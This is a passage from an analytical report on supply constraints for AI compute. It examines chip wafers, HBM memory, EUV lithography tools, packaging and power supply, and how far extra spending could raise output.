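Rising rents are good evidence that compute as a whole was scarce, but they don't show which input was short. The rent for an H100 in a working data centre also covers its power connection, so it would rise in a shortage of either power or chips. On-demand rents may also jump more than prices under long contracts, because they apply to the small amount of capacity that large customers have not reserved. Memory prices are more specific evidence, because a shortage of electricity would not make DRAM more expensive. For logic chips, refused orders are more informative than prices, because TSMC has not raised its prices nearly as sharply as the memory makers have.

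### What TSMC and Nvidia said most recently

In November 2025, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said demand was about three times what the company could produce, according to CNAS. In January 2026 he said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply, not power. By April he expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027 at the earliest.

*TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes C.C. Wei in June calling supply "a little bit tight". But a month later he said the capacity gap was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026).

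Press reports of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call also differ on whether the shortage would worsen, though both indicate that it would not end soon. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei said the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

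TSMC's actions are more convincing than its wording. On the same call, Wei said that the company does not normally add capacity to a manufacturing generation once it has reached its target, according to a Chinese transcript by 张, in *台积电法说会*. But TSMC was planning several new 3 nm fabs and had just added another, due to start production in 2028. It would be unlikely to make this exception if it expected demand to disappear soon.

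On the other hand, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its investment budget for the year unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). This could reflect caution about demand, or TSMC might not have been able to usefully spend more before the end of the year, since 박 reports that manufacturing equipment was also in short supply.

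Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were so short of compute that doubling it would quadruple their revenue. He was describing demand for his own company's products, so the estimate deserves some scepticism. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year before. Some of that increase came from higher prices, so the number of chips may have grown more slowly. Still, suppliers were delivering far more than before and customers wanted even more, which shows that a shortage can coincide with very rapid growth.

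### Why the accounts disagree

CNAS dates the packaging shortage to 2023, while Epoch AI calls packaging the first major bottleneck and dates it to late 2024 and early 2025. Most of this disagreement arises because Epoch AI's data starts in 2024 and can't show an earlier shortage. Both accounts could also be right, because TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity during 2024 and the four designers were still using nearly all of it at the end of the year.

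Packaging problems continued for some companies beyond 2025. CNAS reports that a lack of CoWoS packaging capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. By then, SemiAnalysis was reporting that packaging constraints were easing across the industry as a whole.

Microsoft and OpenAI also emphasised different bottlenecks. Microsoft emphasised energy in late 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the bottleneck moves back and forth and was chips again. In March, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, specifically named memory. CNAS explains that a company's tightest limit depends on the contracts it has signed and the assets it already owns.

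Two companies might each want two gigawatts of AI capacity. One has chips for two gigawatts but power for only one, while the other has power for two but chips for only one. The first will say power is the bottleneck, and the second will say chips. Together they have enough of both for three gigawatts, but they can run only two unless they trade. Renting space to each other would add a gigawatt without anyone building a power station or a fab. Extra money would help them only if it made such a deal possible.

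One shortage can also cause another. A company that expects to lack power will order fewer chips, so its suppliers will build less capacity, as CNAS points out. When the power arrives, there may be too few chips. TSMC similarly sees little point in building much more CoWoS packaging capacity than its supply of 3 nm wafers can fill, according to Chiam and colleagues. If a state found many more wafers, packaging might therefore become the limit again, although other companies can do some of this work.

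A shortage of one input sometimes eases a shortage of another. When memory prices rise, phones become more expensive, people buy fewer of them, and phone makers need fewer logic wafers. That would free 3 nm capacity for AI chips, but the memory shortage would also make those chips harder to complete.

Power could also return as the main limit. CNAS warns that restricting chip exports to allied countries could cause this, since American companies rely on data centres there. Ganglani reports that in October 2026 investors were still worried about delays in data-centre construction. TSMC was more optimistic. In 张's transcript, Wei says that the company had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and that the results were good so far.

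### Suppliers' incentives and duplicate orders

Suppliers can benefit from talk of scarcity, because worried customers sign earlier and accept worse terms. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC's October call mainly as an assertion of bargaining power. While chip shares were falling across Asia, partly on fears that AI companies would run short of money, TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand. A lab that says it lacks compute is likewise telling investors that it has plenty of customers.

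But a supplier that admits it can't meet demand gives its customers a reason to look elsewhere, and Chiam and colleagues expect some of TSMC's customers to try Intel or Samsung. Investors don't automatically believe suppliers either. SK Hynix's shares rose sharply on the day of its October results but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak.

Buyers can make a shortage look larger than it is by ordering more than they need. After the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers double-booked, placing the same order with more than one supplier. This could happen again in memory, which has three main suppliers. A company that depends on TSMC has fewer alternative suppliers, but it can still inflate its order. If it needs 100 wafers and expects to get a third of what it requests, it has a reason to request 300. If every buyer did this, orders could be three times supply even though all of them got what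 they needed.

Rents for old chips make that extreme case hard to believe, because people don't usually pay more for three-year-old hardware when they already have enough. Suppliers also try to detect inflated orders. TSMC plans with its customers' customers as well as its direct customers, and Wei has said he is nervous about whether demand is real. 박 reports that TSMC estimated demand still exceeded supply after allowing for data-centre construction, customers' finances and power. These checks make a large real shortage likely, but they don't give its exact size.

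### The same shortage with two different supply curves

Even a precise measure of the shortage would not give the elasticity of supply. Suppose buyers truly want 300 wafers at today's price and TSMC makes 100, the ratio Wei described in November 2025. Suppose also that the demand elasticity is 1 and the price rises until demand matches output.

If the elasticity of supply is 0.1, the price rises to about 2.7 times its original level, and output rises from 100 to only about 110. If the elasticity is 1, the price rises to about 1.7 times the original and output reaches about 173. The first case might describe the next year, and the second might describe a period long enough to build new fabs. In both cases, TSMC would have started with the same unmet orders and full production lines.

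## Production data on how fast chip output can grow

Whether extra spending mostly raises chip prices or chip output depends on how long manufacturers take to add capacity. This can take from about six months to about five years, depending on which production step is at full capacity.

### From order to finished chip

If a factory has spare capacity, a customer can get finished AI chips about half a year after ordering them. Patel says a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 printed layers, with rounds of depositing, etching and cleaning in between. Chipmakers commonly allow a day to a day and a half per layer, so each wafer takes 10 to 15 weeks. Memory makers can produce the HBM during the same months, though stacking and testing add several weeks to the DRAM's time in the fab. Packaging comes last, about eight weeks before the sale.

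The wait is much longer if the factory is full. In an analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimates that new chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. That leaves six months to a year for installing the tools and qualifying the process. During qualification, engineers run test wafers until enough of the chips work, and customers test samples.

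| Step | Usual time | Why it takes this long |
|---|---|---|
| Building the cleanroom | Two to three years, plus permits | The building must replace all its air every few seconds |
| Delivery of tools | 12 to 18 months | Specialist suppliers make the parts in small numbers |
| Installation and process qualification | Six months to a year | Hundreds of process steps must work together |
| Wafer processing | 10 to 15 weeks | The fab prints about 70 layers one after another |
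| HBM stacking and testing | Several weeks | Every die in the stack has to work |
| Packaging, testing and delivery | About eight weeks | Logic and memory must both be ready |

Some steps in building a fab overlap, since a company can order tools while the building is going up. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. The estimate includes time for slow American permitting, so a fab in Taiwan or South Korea might take less time.

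Money shortens some steps more than others. Elon Musk has said he wants a fab that makes a million wafers a month, more than any existing one. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but doubts he could quickly develop a process to run in it, because that depends on knowledge TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up over decades.

In 2026 the main shortage is cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC would not have enough of it to meet demand for the next two years, and that the company was moving some process steps to other fabs to free up its 3 nm lines. Patel expects no meaningful new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, a chipmaker might have no room for another EUV tool even if a state paid for it.

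Memory makers have a few shortcuts for adding capacity. Micron bought a Taiwanese fab that made older kinds of chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to fit more production into their existing sites. But the number of suitable buildings is limited, and a company can't quickly convert a logic fab to DRAM because the two need different mixes of tools.

Packaging is much easier to expand, as TSMC showed in 2025, and outside companies can help. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia used the packaging company Amkor for H200s bound for China, and Amazon and Google have started using a rival process from Intel.

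### What one gigawatt takes

Patel calculated his estimate of three and a half EUV tools per gigawatt for Nvidia's Rubin generation. He counts about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Many of the layers on these wafers need an EUV tool, and he works out how many tools those layers require.

1. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes.
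2. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes. That works out at roughly five passes for each of these other wafers.
3. One tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Two million passes therefore need about 3.4 tools running for a year, which Patel rounds to three and a half.
5. At $300 million to $400 million each, that gives his total of about $1.2 billion, against $50 billion for the whole gigawatt.

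The number of EUV tools needed depends on their speed. At 100 wafers an hour, two and a half would be enough to make a gigawatt of chips a year. Chipmakers still use EUV tools from around 2020, so three and a half of them can make a gigawatt of chips every year for about a decade. Each additional tool therefore supports almost 0.3 gigawatts a year, or about $14 billion of data-centre investment, if everything else is available.

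Wafers are cheap by the same standard. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly $20,000 a wafer, 55,000 wafers cost $1.1 billion. If TSMC doubled its price, the gigawatt would cost only about 2 percent more. AI companies could easily pay that, so TSMC's existing customers could match a higher offer from a state.

Patel also uses his figures to estimate an upper limit for 2030. Chipmakers already own 250 to 300 EUV tools, and he expects ASML's deliveries to raise the total to about 700. If they all worked for AI, they could make chips for 200 gigawatts a year, but phones, PCs and other devices will need some of the tools. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, or 52 a year, which would take about a quarter of that output. One lab could plausibly get that much, but Patel doubts that every lab with similar ambitions could.

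### Why ASML can't simply build more tools

An EUV tool has four main parts. Cymer, a San Diego company owned by ASML, makes the light source, which drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one with a laser three times to make it give off extreme ultraviolet light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus this light, about 18 for each tool, and a slight flaw in a mirror's coating or curve can ruin the pattern. The other two parts are moving stages, one for the wafer and one for the stencil that carries the chip design. They accelerate in opposite directions at about 9 g and must still line up to within about a nanometre.

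ASML tests the finished machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it again. This takes many months.

Zeiss needs to make only about 1,200 of these mirrors a year for 65 tools, so the work is closer to a craft than to mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, and he says more than 10,000 suppliers contribute to the machine in some way. Extra money can pay for training and new workshops, but the new staff and workshops will take years to produce mirrors.

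In March 2026 Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML now plans faster growth than he forecast. In its first-quarter guidance, the company promised at least 60 tools for 2026 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In July, ASML (2026) raised this to about 65, planned a 30 percent increase in capacity for 2027, and said it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028.

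| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's guidance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 70 tools | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | No exact figure | About 110, under investigation |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | No figure |

The new tools are also faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on the July call that 30 percent more EUV tools in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

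ASML found most of the increase inside its existing buildings. In Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the same call, Dassen describes moving prototypes and research machines out of production space and shortening the time each tool takes to build. He adds that ASML could draw on investments its suppliers had already made in the parts with the longest lead times. Growth beyond these plans may be slower, because ASML can move its prototypes out only once and its suppliers will eventually use up their spare capacity.

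A bad demand forecast limited ASML's shipments of immersion tools, the older machines that print the less demanding layers of advanced chips. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of these tools than customers turned out to want, so shipments in the first half of 2026 were low. ASML expects to catch up in the second half, but the full-year total will be only about 130, roughly the same as in 2025.

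By October 2026, even the new EUV plans looked too small. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet saying planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year. He was looking for ways to exceed the second 30 percent increase. In July he had said ASML had the capacity to meet demand, though he warned that demand was still changing.

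This is hard to describe as a price elasticity, because ASML changed its plans in response to orders and forecasts, with little change in price. Dassen said that ASML had more room to raise prices than before, but that long order lead times would delay the effect. A state would therefore probably do more to raise output by placing a firm order several years ahead than by offering to pay extra.

A new order would also have to wait. According to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, Fouquet said in July that customers had booked nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV capacity through 2027. A public guarantee for 2028 might pay ASML to do what it already planned, because it was preparing to make 110 tools without orders for all of them.

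A guarantee for 2029 or 2030 would have a better chance of adding tools. Some customers have shown interest in ordering for those years, but that interest may not lead to sales, and their forecasts can still change (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM needs three to four times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, mainly because it has to transfer data much faster. The newest HBM stacks exchange data with the processor through 2,048 connections at once, while ordinary DRAM has room for only 64 or 128 along the same length of chip edge. The HBM connections run through holes in each die, and these holes and the circuits around them take up space that could otherwise store data.

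Makers also lose more of what they produce. If a stack has 12 layers and each has a 98 percent chance of working after assembly, only about 78 percent of stacks will be good. Losses are harder to avoid with faster memory, and Chiam and colleagues report that manufacturers are struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wants for Rubin without too many failures. The researchers put the wafer ratio at about three in early 2026 and expect it to approach four as makers switch to the newest generation.

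Paying a memory maker to switch a line from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore removes three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it adds. AI companies would bear some of that loss, because their servers need ordinary DRAM too. Each main processor in a Rubin system comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation.

Memory makers used to increase output partly by fitting more data onto each wafer. CNAS reports that this improvement has stalled over the past decade, so growth now depends more on building fabs.

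The price rises of 2025 give a rough idea of how little supply can respond in the short run. The steepest rise left some DRAM at over seven times its starting price. Even if output rose 20 percent in response, which is a generous assumption, the elasticity of supply would be only about 0.09. Many buyers had contracts at lower prices, so the average increase was probably smaller. If average prices only doubled, the same growth in output would imply an elasticity of about 0.26.

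### Why chipmakers cut investment in 2023 and 2024

Memory makers were losing money on each sale in 2023 because prices were low, so they had little reason to build more fabs. They had also seen many competitors go bankrupt after earlier booms.

The pandemic gave chipmakers another reason for caution. According to CNAS, carmakers cancelled chip orders early on because they expected a slump, then found that chipmakers had given their capacity to other customers. Cars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Fear of shortages led to the double-booking and the glut that followed.

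TSMC was cautious too, and it prefers customers whose demand looks steady. According to CNAS, it reserves some capacity for established customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Patel says TSMC would rather make Amazon's ordinary processors than Amazon's AI chips, because it expects the processor business to be more stable. A government that could commit for ten years might appeal to TSMC, but governments that set budgets every year would struggle to make that promise.

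The memory shortage shows how these delays add up. Patel's firm was arguing in 2024 that reasoning models would need much more memory. He says it took about a year for this to affect prices and another three to six months for makers to start building fabs. Those fabs take two years to build, so new supply arrives more than three years after the first warnings. A state could have saved more than a year by acting on those warnings and getting construction started before prices rose. But it would have needed to trust an outside forecast more than the memory makers did, and if the forecast had been wrong, it would have been left paying for empty fabs.

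### Capacity taken from phones and PCs

Money can shift existing chip capacity to AI much faster than it can add new capacity. If phone makers give up wafers before production starts, TSMC can use the same lines for AI chips and deliver them about half a year later.

Chiam and colleagues count 437,000 wafers in 3 nm smartphone orders for 2026. A quarter of these, about 109,000 wafers, would be enough for either the 700,000 additional Rubin chips mentioned earlier or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. Patel counts 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, so a quarter of the phone wafers would be enough for about two gigawatts, and all of them for only about eight.

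Chiam and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check on memory supply. Each Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 700,000 of them need about 200 million gigabytes. HBM takes four times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte, so this uses as much capacity as 800 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Rubin systems have one main processor for every two AI chips, and the 350,000 processors need another 540 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The total is equivalent to just over 1.3 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. A 10 percent fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free almost 1.4 billion.

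So, in theory, a modest fall in consumer sales could free about enough memory. But Chiam and colleagues believe memory makers' plans already assume a fall of 10 to 15 percent, so other buyers are probably counting on that memory. To free more, extra spending would have to push consumer sales down further.

Cutting production of the phones that free up memory also doesn't usually free up 3 nm wafers. Patel says that the Chinese brands Xiaomi and Oppo are halving production of their cheap and mid-range phones, which use some memory but mostly older logic chips. Chips made from 3 nm wafers go into expensive phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to price. By Patel's figures, the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone used to cost about $50 and now cost about $150. An extra $100 matters less on a $1,000 phone than a smaller increase does on a $150 phone.

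Apple may free many of the wafers anyway by moving its new phones to TSMC's 2 nm process, and AI companies are already next in line for them. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. A state that paid for the same capacity would therefore probably take it from another AI company. This source of supply will also be nearly used up by the end of 2027.

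### Getting more from existing factories

Tool upgrades are one of the few ways to raise output substantially without a new building. ASML sells upgrades that let older tools process more wafers, and its service and upgrade business brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fouquet says in Statementdog's transcript that customers want as many upgrades as they can get, as well as new tools. Public money could help a chipmaker that had put off upgrades for lack of funds, but none of the large ones appears to be in that position. Nordqvist notes that the rest of the factory also has to keep up with the faster tools.

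Dwarkesh asked Patel whether AI chip designers could return to older 7 nm fabs to make up for a shortage of newer ones, since the raw calculating speed of chips had improved only about threefold at a given precision. Patel replied that this comparison leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data. Large models run across many chips, and older designs move data between them more slowly. He said Nvidia's Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper on some tasks, although both are made with similar manufacturing processes. Companies might still use 7 nm if they became desperate enough, but those chips would also need HBM, which is scarce.

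Better cooling could also get more computing performance from each wafer. AI chips now draw about one watt per square millimetre. Patel suggests that doubling that power density might raise performance by 20 percent, though it would need more elaborate cooling. The extra cooling could be worth paying for if a company has no way to get more wafers.

### When customers offer to pay for the factory

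Large customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's production lines and EUV tools, which suggests that lack of money is not limiting expansion. A state offer on the same terms would mostly save those customers the expense. Paying for EUV tools would not increase their supply before 2028 either, because ASML has sold nearly all of its output until then.

A memory maker can have good reasons to refuse even a free production line. Suppose each of the three large makers sells 100 units at $10, and customers pay for lines that let each make 10 more. If the extra supply pushes the price down to $8.50, each maker's revenue falls from $1,000 to $935, while its running costs go up. A promise from a company or a state to buy the extra output at a fixed price would solve this problem.

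A state could offer such a promise for longer than most private customers can. It could also pay for things that help all buyers. If an AI company paid Zeiss to train more mirror-makers, the extra tools might go to chipmakers that serve its rivals, so no single company has much reason to pay. The same is true of cleanroom space kept empty until somebody needs it. Public money would probably replace the least private money in these areas.

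A guarantee to buy ten additional EUV tools would cost at most about $4 billion, even if nobody else wanted them. The same money would pay for about a tenth of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. The ten tools could support almost three gigawatts of chips every year if there were enough cleanrooms, memory and other equipment. Those would cost far more than the EUV tools, which account for only about 28 percent of the cost of a 3 nm wafer. ASML's suppliers would also still have to find a way to build the additional tools.

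How much time a large public programme could save is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks massive upfront spending could shorten lead times, but says there is little evidence on how much time a given sum would save. ASML now plans to reach about 110 tools a year roughly two years earlier than Patel thought possible, which is a reason for some optimism, although private orders were enough to bring about that change.

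The table shows what further money could change, counting from late 2026. The elasticities in the last row are rough inferences from lead times, not measurements. They cover only new output, not capacity taken from phones and PCs.

| | Within one year | Within three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Move some 3 nm capacity from phones, upgrade existing tools | Equip cleanrooms already under construction sooner | Open fabs that nobody had planned to build |
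| HBM | Switch lines from ordinary DRAM, at three or four gigabytes lost for each one gained | Fill the memory fabs due from late 2027 more quickly | Open more fabs, perhaps with denser memory designs |
| Packaging | Add lines and hire outside companies | Expand as far as the supply of wafers and HBM allows | Keep pace with new fabs |
| EUV tools | Change who gets them, but hardly how many there are | Add some in 2028 and more in 2029, if suppliers start preparing now | Add many more, using new workshops and newly trained staff |
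| Rough supply elasticity of AI chips | 0.1 or less | 0.3 to 1 | 1 or more, if suppliers expect demand to last |

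## Project records on whether electricity limits the pace

AI chips can't run without power, and some power equipment now takes about as long to arrive as a new chip fab takes to build. If electricity still limits the pace, as it did for many AI companies in 2024 and 2025, power is an obvious place for a state to spend money, because far more companies can make generators than can make EUV tools.

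### What a data centre needs before it can switch on

A data centre needs a power station with spare capacity. Electricity travels from the station at high voltage to reduce losses, so the site needs transformers to lower the voltage, and switchgear, the heavy switches and breakers that route the current and cut it off after a fault. On Patel's figures, a gigawatt of chips needs roughly one and a half gigawatts of generating capacity. He adds 20 to 30 percent for cooling and losses, and says that the operator of PJM, which he thinks is the largest American grid, wants about 20 percent spare capacity on top.

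Most data centres also need a grid connection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains how developers get one. The grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new power station or data centre attached. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator estimates the cost of upgrading it, and the developer decides whether to continue. A second study works out the physical connection and its cost. If the developer accepts that cost too, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

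Withdrawals can delay the projects behind them in the queue. Each study assumes that the upgrades planned for earlier projects will exist, so when one of those projects pulls out, the operator may have to repeat the later studies. The median power station waited 55 months for a connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue. In Texas, that queue held 143.5 gigawatts of data centres in October 2025, and the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 gigawatts at once.

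### Waiting times and prices in 2026

The turbine waits in the table come from Utility Dive, an American trade publication. Oil & Gas 360 (2026) gives the wait for a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive another. The transformer and transmission figures are older and come from a 2024 report by Epoch AI. However, *The Great Power Up*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, also says that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years.

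| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months |
| Large gas turbine | About five years |
| Complete combined-cycle plant | Five years in 2025, up from three and a half in 2023 |
| Large transformer | Up to two years |
| Grid connection for a power station | 55 months |
| New transmission line | About ten years |

Gas turbine order books have grown quickly. GE Vernova, one of the three makers of the largest turbines, had 62 gigawatts on order or under reservation in autumn 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). It had 116 by the end of June 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*) and 122 three months later (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). It shipped 5 gigawatts in those three months, so its order book equals about six years of output at that rate. The company has started selling delivery slots for 2032, and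 it expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. Its competitor Mitsubishi Power has full order books through 2030 (S&P Global, 2026, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*).

Turbine makers can expand more cheaply than chipmakers. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* reports that GE Vernova is spending a little over $160 million, about half the price of one EUV tool, to raise its output from about 50 large turbines a year to 70 to 80 by late 2026. A 40 to 60 percent increase in output after a 50 percent price rise would suggest a supply elasticity of around 1, but the true figure is probably lower because prices had already been climbing for years before that rise. The hardest parts to make are the blades for the hottest section, which only a handful of suppliers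 can produce in quantity.

The turbine accounts for only 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, and the rest of the plant has become more expensive too. Oladimeji's *New Gas Plant Construction Costs Jump 66% Amid Data Center Demand* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found plants cost less than $1,500 per kilowatt in 2023 and $2,157 in 2025. IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026), which opposes much of this construction, puts the newest proposals at $2,500 per kilowatt or more, usually excluding the cost of financing and pipelines.

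### Why Epoch AI expected power to run short first

In a 2024 report on how large training runs could get by 2030, Epoch AI concluded that power would probably run short first and chips second. If growth stayed on trend, the largest run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1, which drew 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that one campus could get between 1 and 5 gigawatts, so a lab might have to spread its training over several sites.

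Epoch AI was less worried about cost than about slow grid connections, transformers, transmission lines and political opposition. It calculated that building and running gas plants for H100s would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips, including carbon capture. It expected this to reach 40 percent by 2030, because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing while the power needed for each calculation fell only fourfold. Gas plants have since become more expensive, and an ordinary one now costs about as much per kilowatt as Epoch AI had assumed for one with carbon capture.

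The report also predicted that packaging and HBM would limit chip production more than wafers would. By 2026, TSMC's 3 nm lines were full, and Epoch AI had changed its mind about power. A December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

Patel agrees, because buyers have many alternatives to a large turbine. He counts more than 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, which have orders from data centres for hundreds of gigawatts. He also points out that grids have to meet demand on the hottest days, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. He thinks data centres could use another 20 percent of the American grid, about 200 gigawatts, if batteries or small power stations covered the few hours of peak demand. He admits that regulations make this difficult.

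Other analysts still consider power the main constraint. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that electricity increasingly limits how much working compute American money and engineering can produce. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* makes a similar case about the speed of grid connections, and Works in Progress calls connection the main bottleneck. These arguments show that connecting to the grid is slow, but labs can sometimes bypass it. Many of the figures in Works in Progress also date from 2023 to 2025, before the worst of the 3 nm chip shortage.

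### The power bill and the rent

A gigawatt of chips running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, or about 11 million once cooling and losses add 25 percent. Gas Outlook (2026) reports that the financial firm Lazard puts the average cost of power from a new combined-cycle plant at $90 per megawatt-hour, up from $78 in 2025. The yearly power bill is therefore about $1 billion, while Dwarkesh and Patel put the rent for a gigawatt of compute at $10 billion to $13 billion a year.

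| | Power at $90 per megawatt-hour | Power at $180 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly power bill per gigawatt of chips | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly rent, if the lab pays the whole increase | $10–13 billion | $11–14 billion |
| Power as a share of rent | 8–10% | 14–18% |

Patel gets a similar answer for a single chip. He estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to $1.50. Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, implies an increase of about 15 cents at full load. Both increases are small compared with the $2.40 an hour that Patel says some labs have agreed to pay for these chips.

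A delay costs much more than expensive electricity. A gigawatt of compute rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, or roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a month. A lab could therefore pay double for electricity all year and about break even if its chips started one month earlier.

Fully off-grid power is a harder test of Patel's argument. David Roberts, an energy journalist, notes that a site without a grid connection needs enough backup to cover a failed generator, which he suggests could mean building double the capacity. At $3,500 per kilowatt, the top of Patel's range, 2.5 gigawatts of generators would cost almost $9 billion. Without backup, and at Patel's normal price of $1,500 per kilowatt, generators for the same data centre would cost less than $2 billion. The extra $7 billion is about 14 percent of the $50 billion Patel allows for a gigawatt of AI capacity. A rich lab could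 pay that, though it would also take on the risk of higher gas prices.

Cheap electricity is therefore a weak way to speed up AI. If a state paid a lab's entire power bill, the lab's compute costs would fall by about a tenth, and the lab would still have to obtain chips.

### Late sites and fast ones

The Information reports that many of the multi-gigawatt sites in the news won't reach full power for years. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with partners, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, out of more than 9 projected by 2029. Patel said in March that data-centre delays had affected Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. He did not say how many of those delays came from power and how many from construction.

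The problem is clearest on the Texas grid. OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* quotes a December 2025 SemiAnalysis analysis, which found that developers there were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, while barely more than one gigawatt had been approved in a year.

Even so, AI companies found power elsewhere. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) says that SemiAnalysis's forecast that American AI power demand would rise from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to over 28 by 2026 proved very accurate. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If electricity had been a hard limit for the whole country, this growth should have slowed. It could still have been faster with more power.

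A company can get around a limited grid connection by generating its own power, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis. Works in Progress says xAI's data centre there could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. SemiAnalysis says xAI's second Memphis project had about 200 megawatts of cooling within six months of starting, whereas Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to build as much. But the cooling figure doesn't show how much power the site had. Patel says xAI had to build a power plant across the state border and deal with regulatory problems that it might have avoided in Texas.

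Far more companies plan to generate their own power than do it today. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March data centres worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running, around 7.5 under construction and about 114 planned.

By September, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros were tracking 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment (*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, 2026). An order is better evidence than a plan because the buyer has money at stake, but the equipment still has to arrive and run reliably. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expect on-site power to serve more than half of the data centres that open each year by 2028 (*US Grid Constraints*, 2026). In March, Patel had expected it to reach about half of new capacity by the end of the decade.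 Both forecasts come from SemiAnalysis, so they aren't independent.

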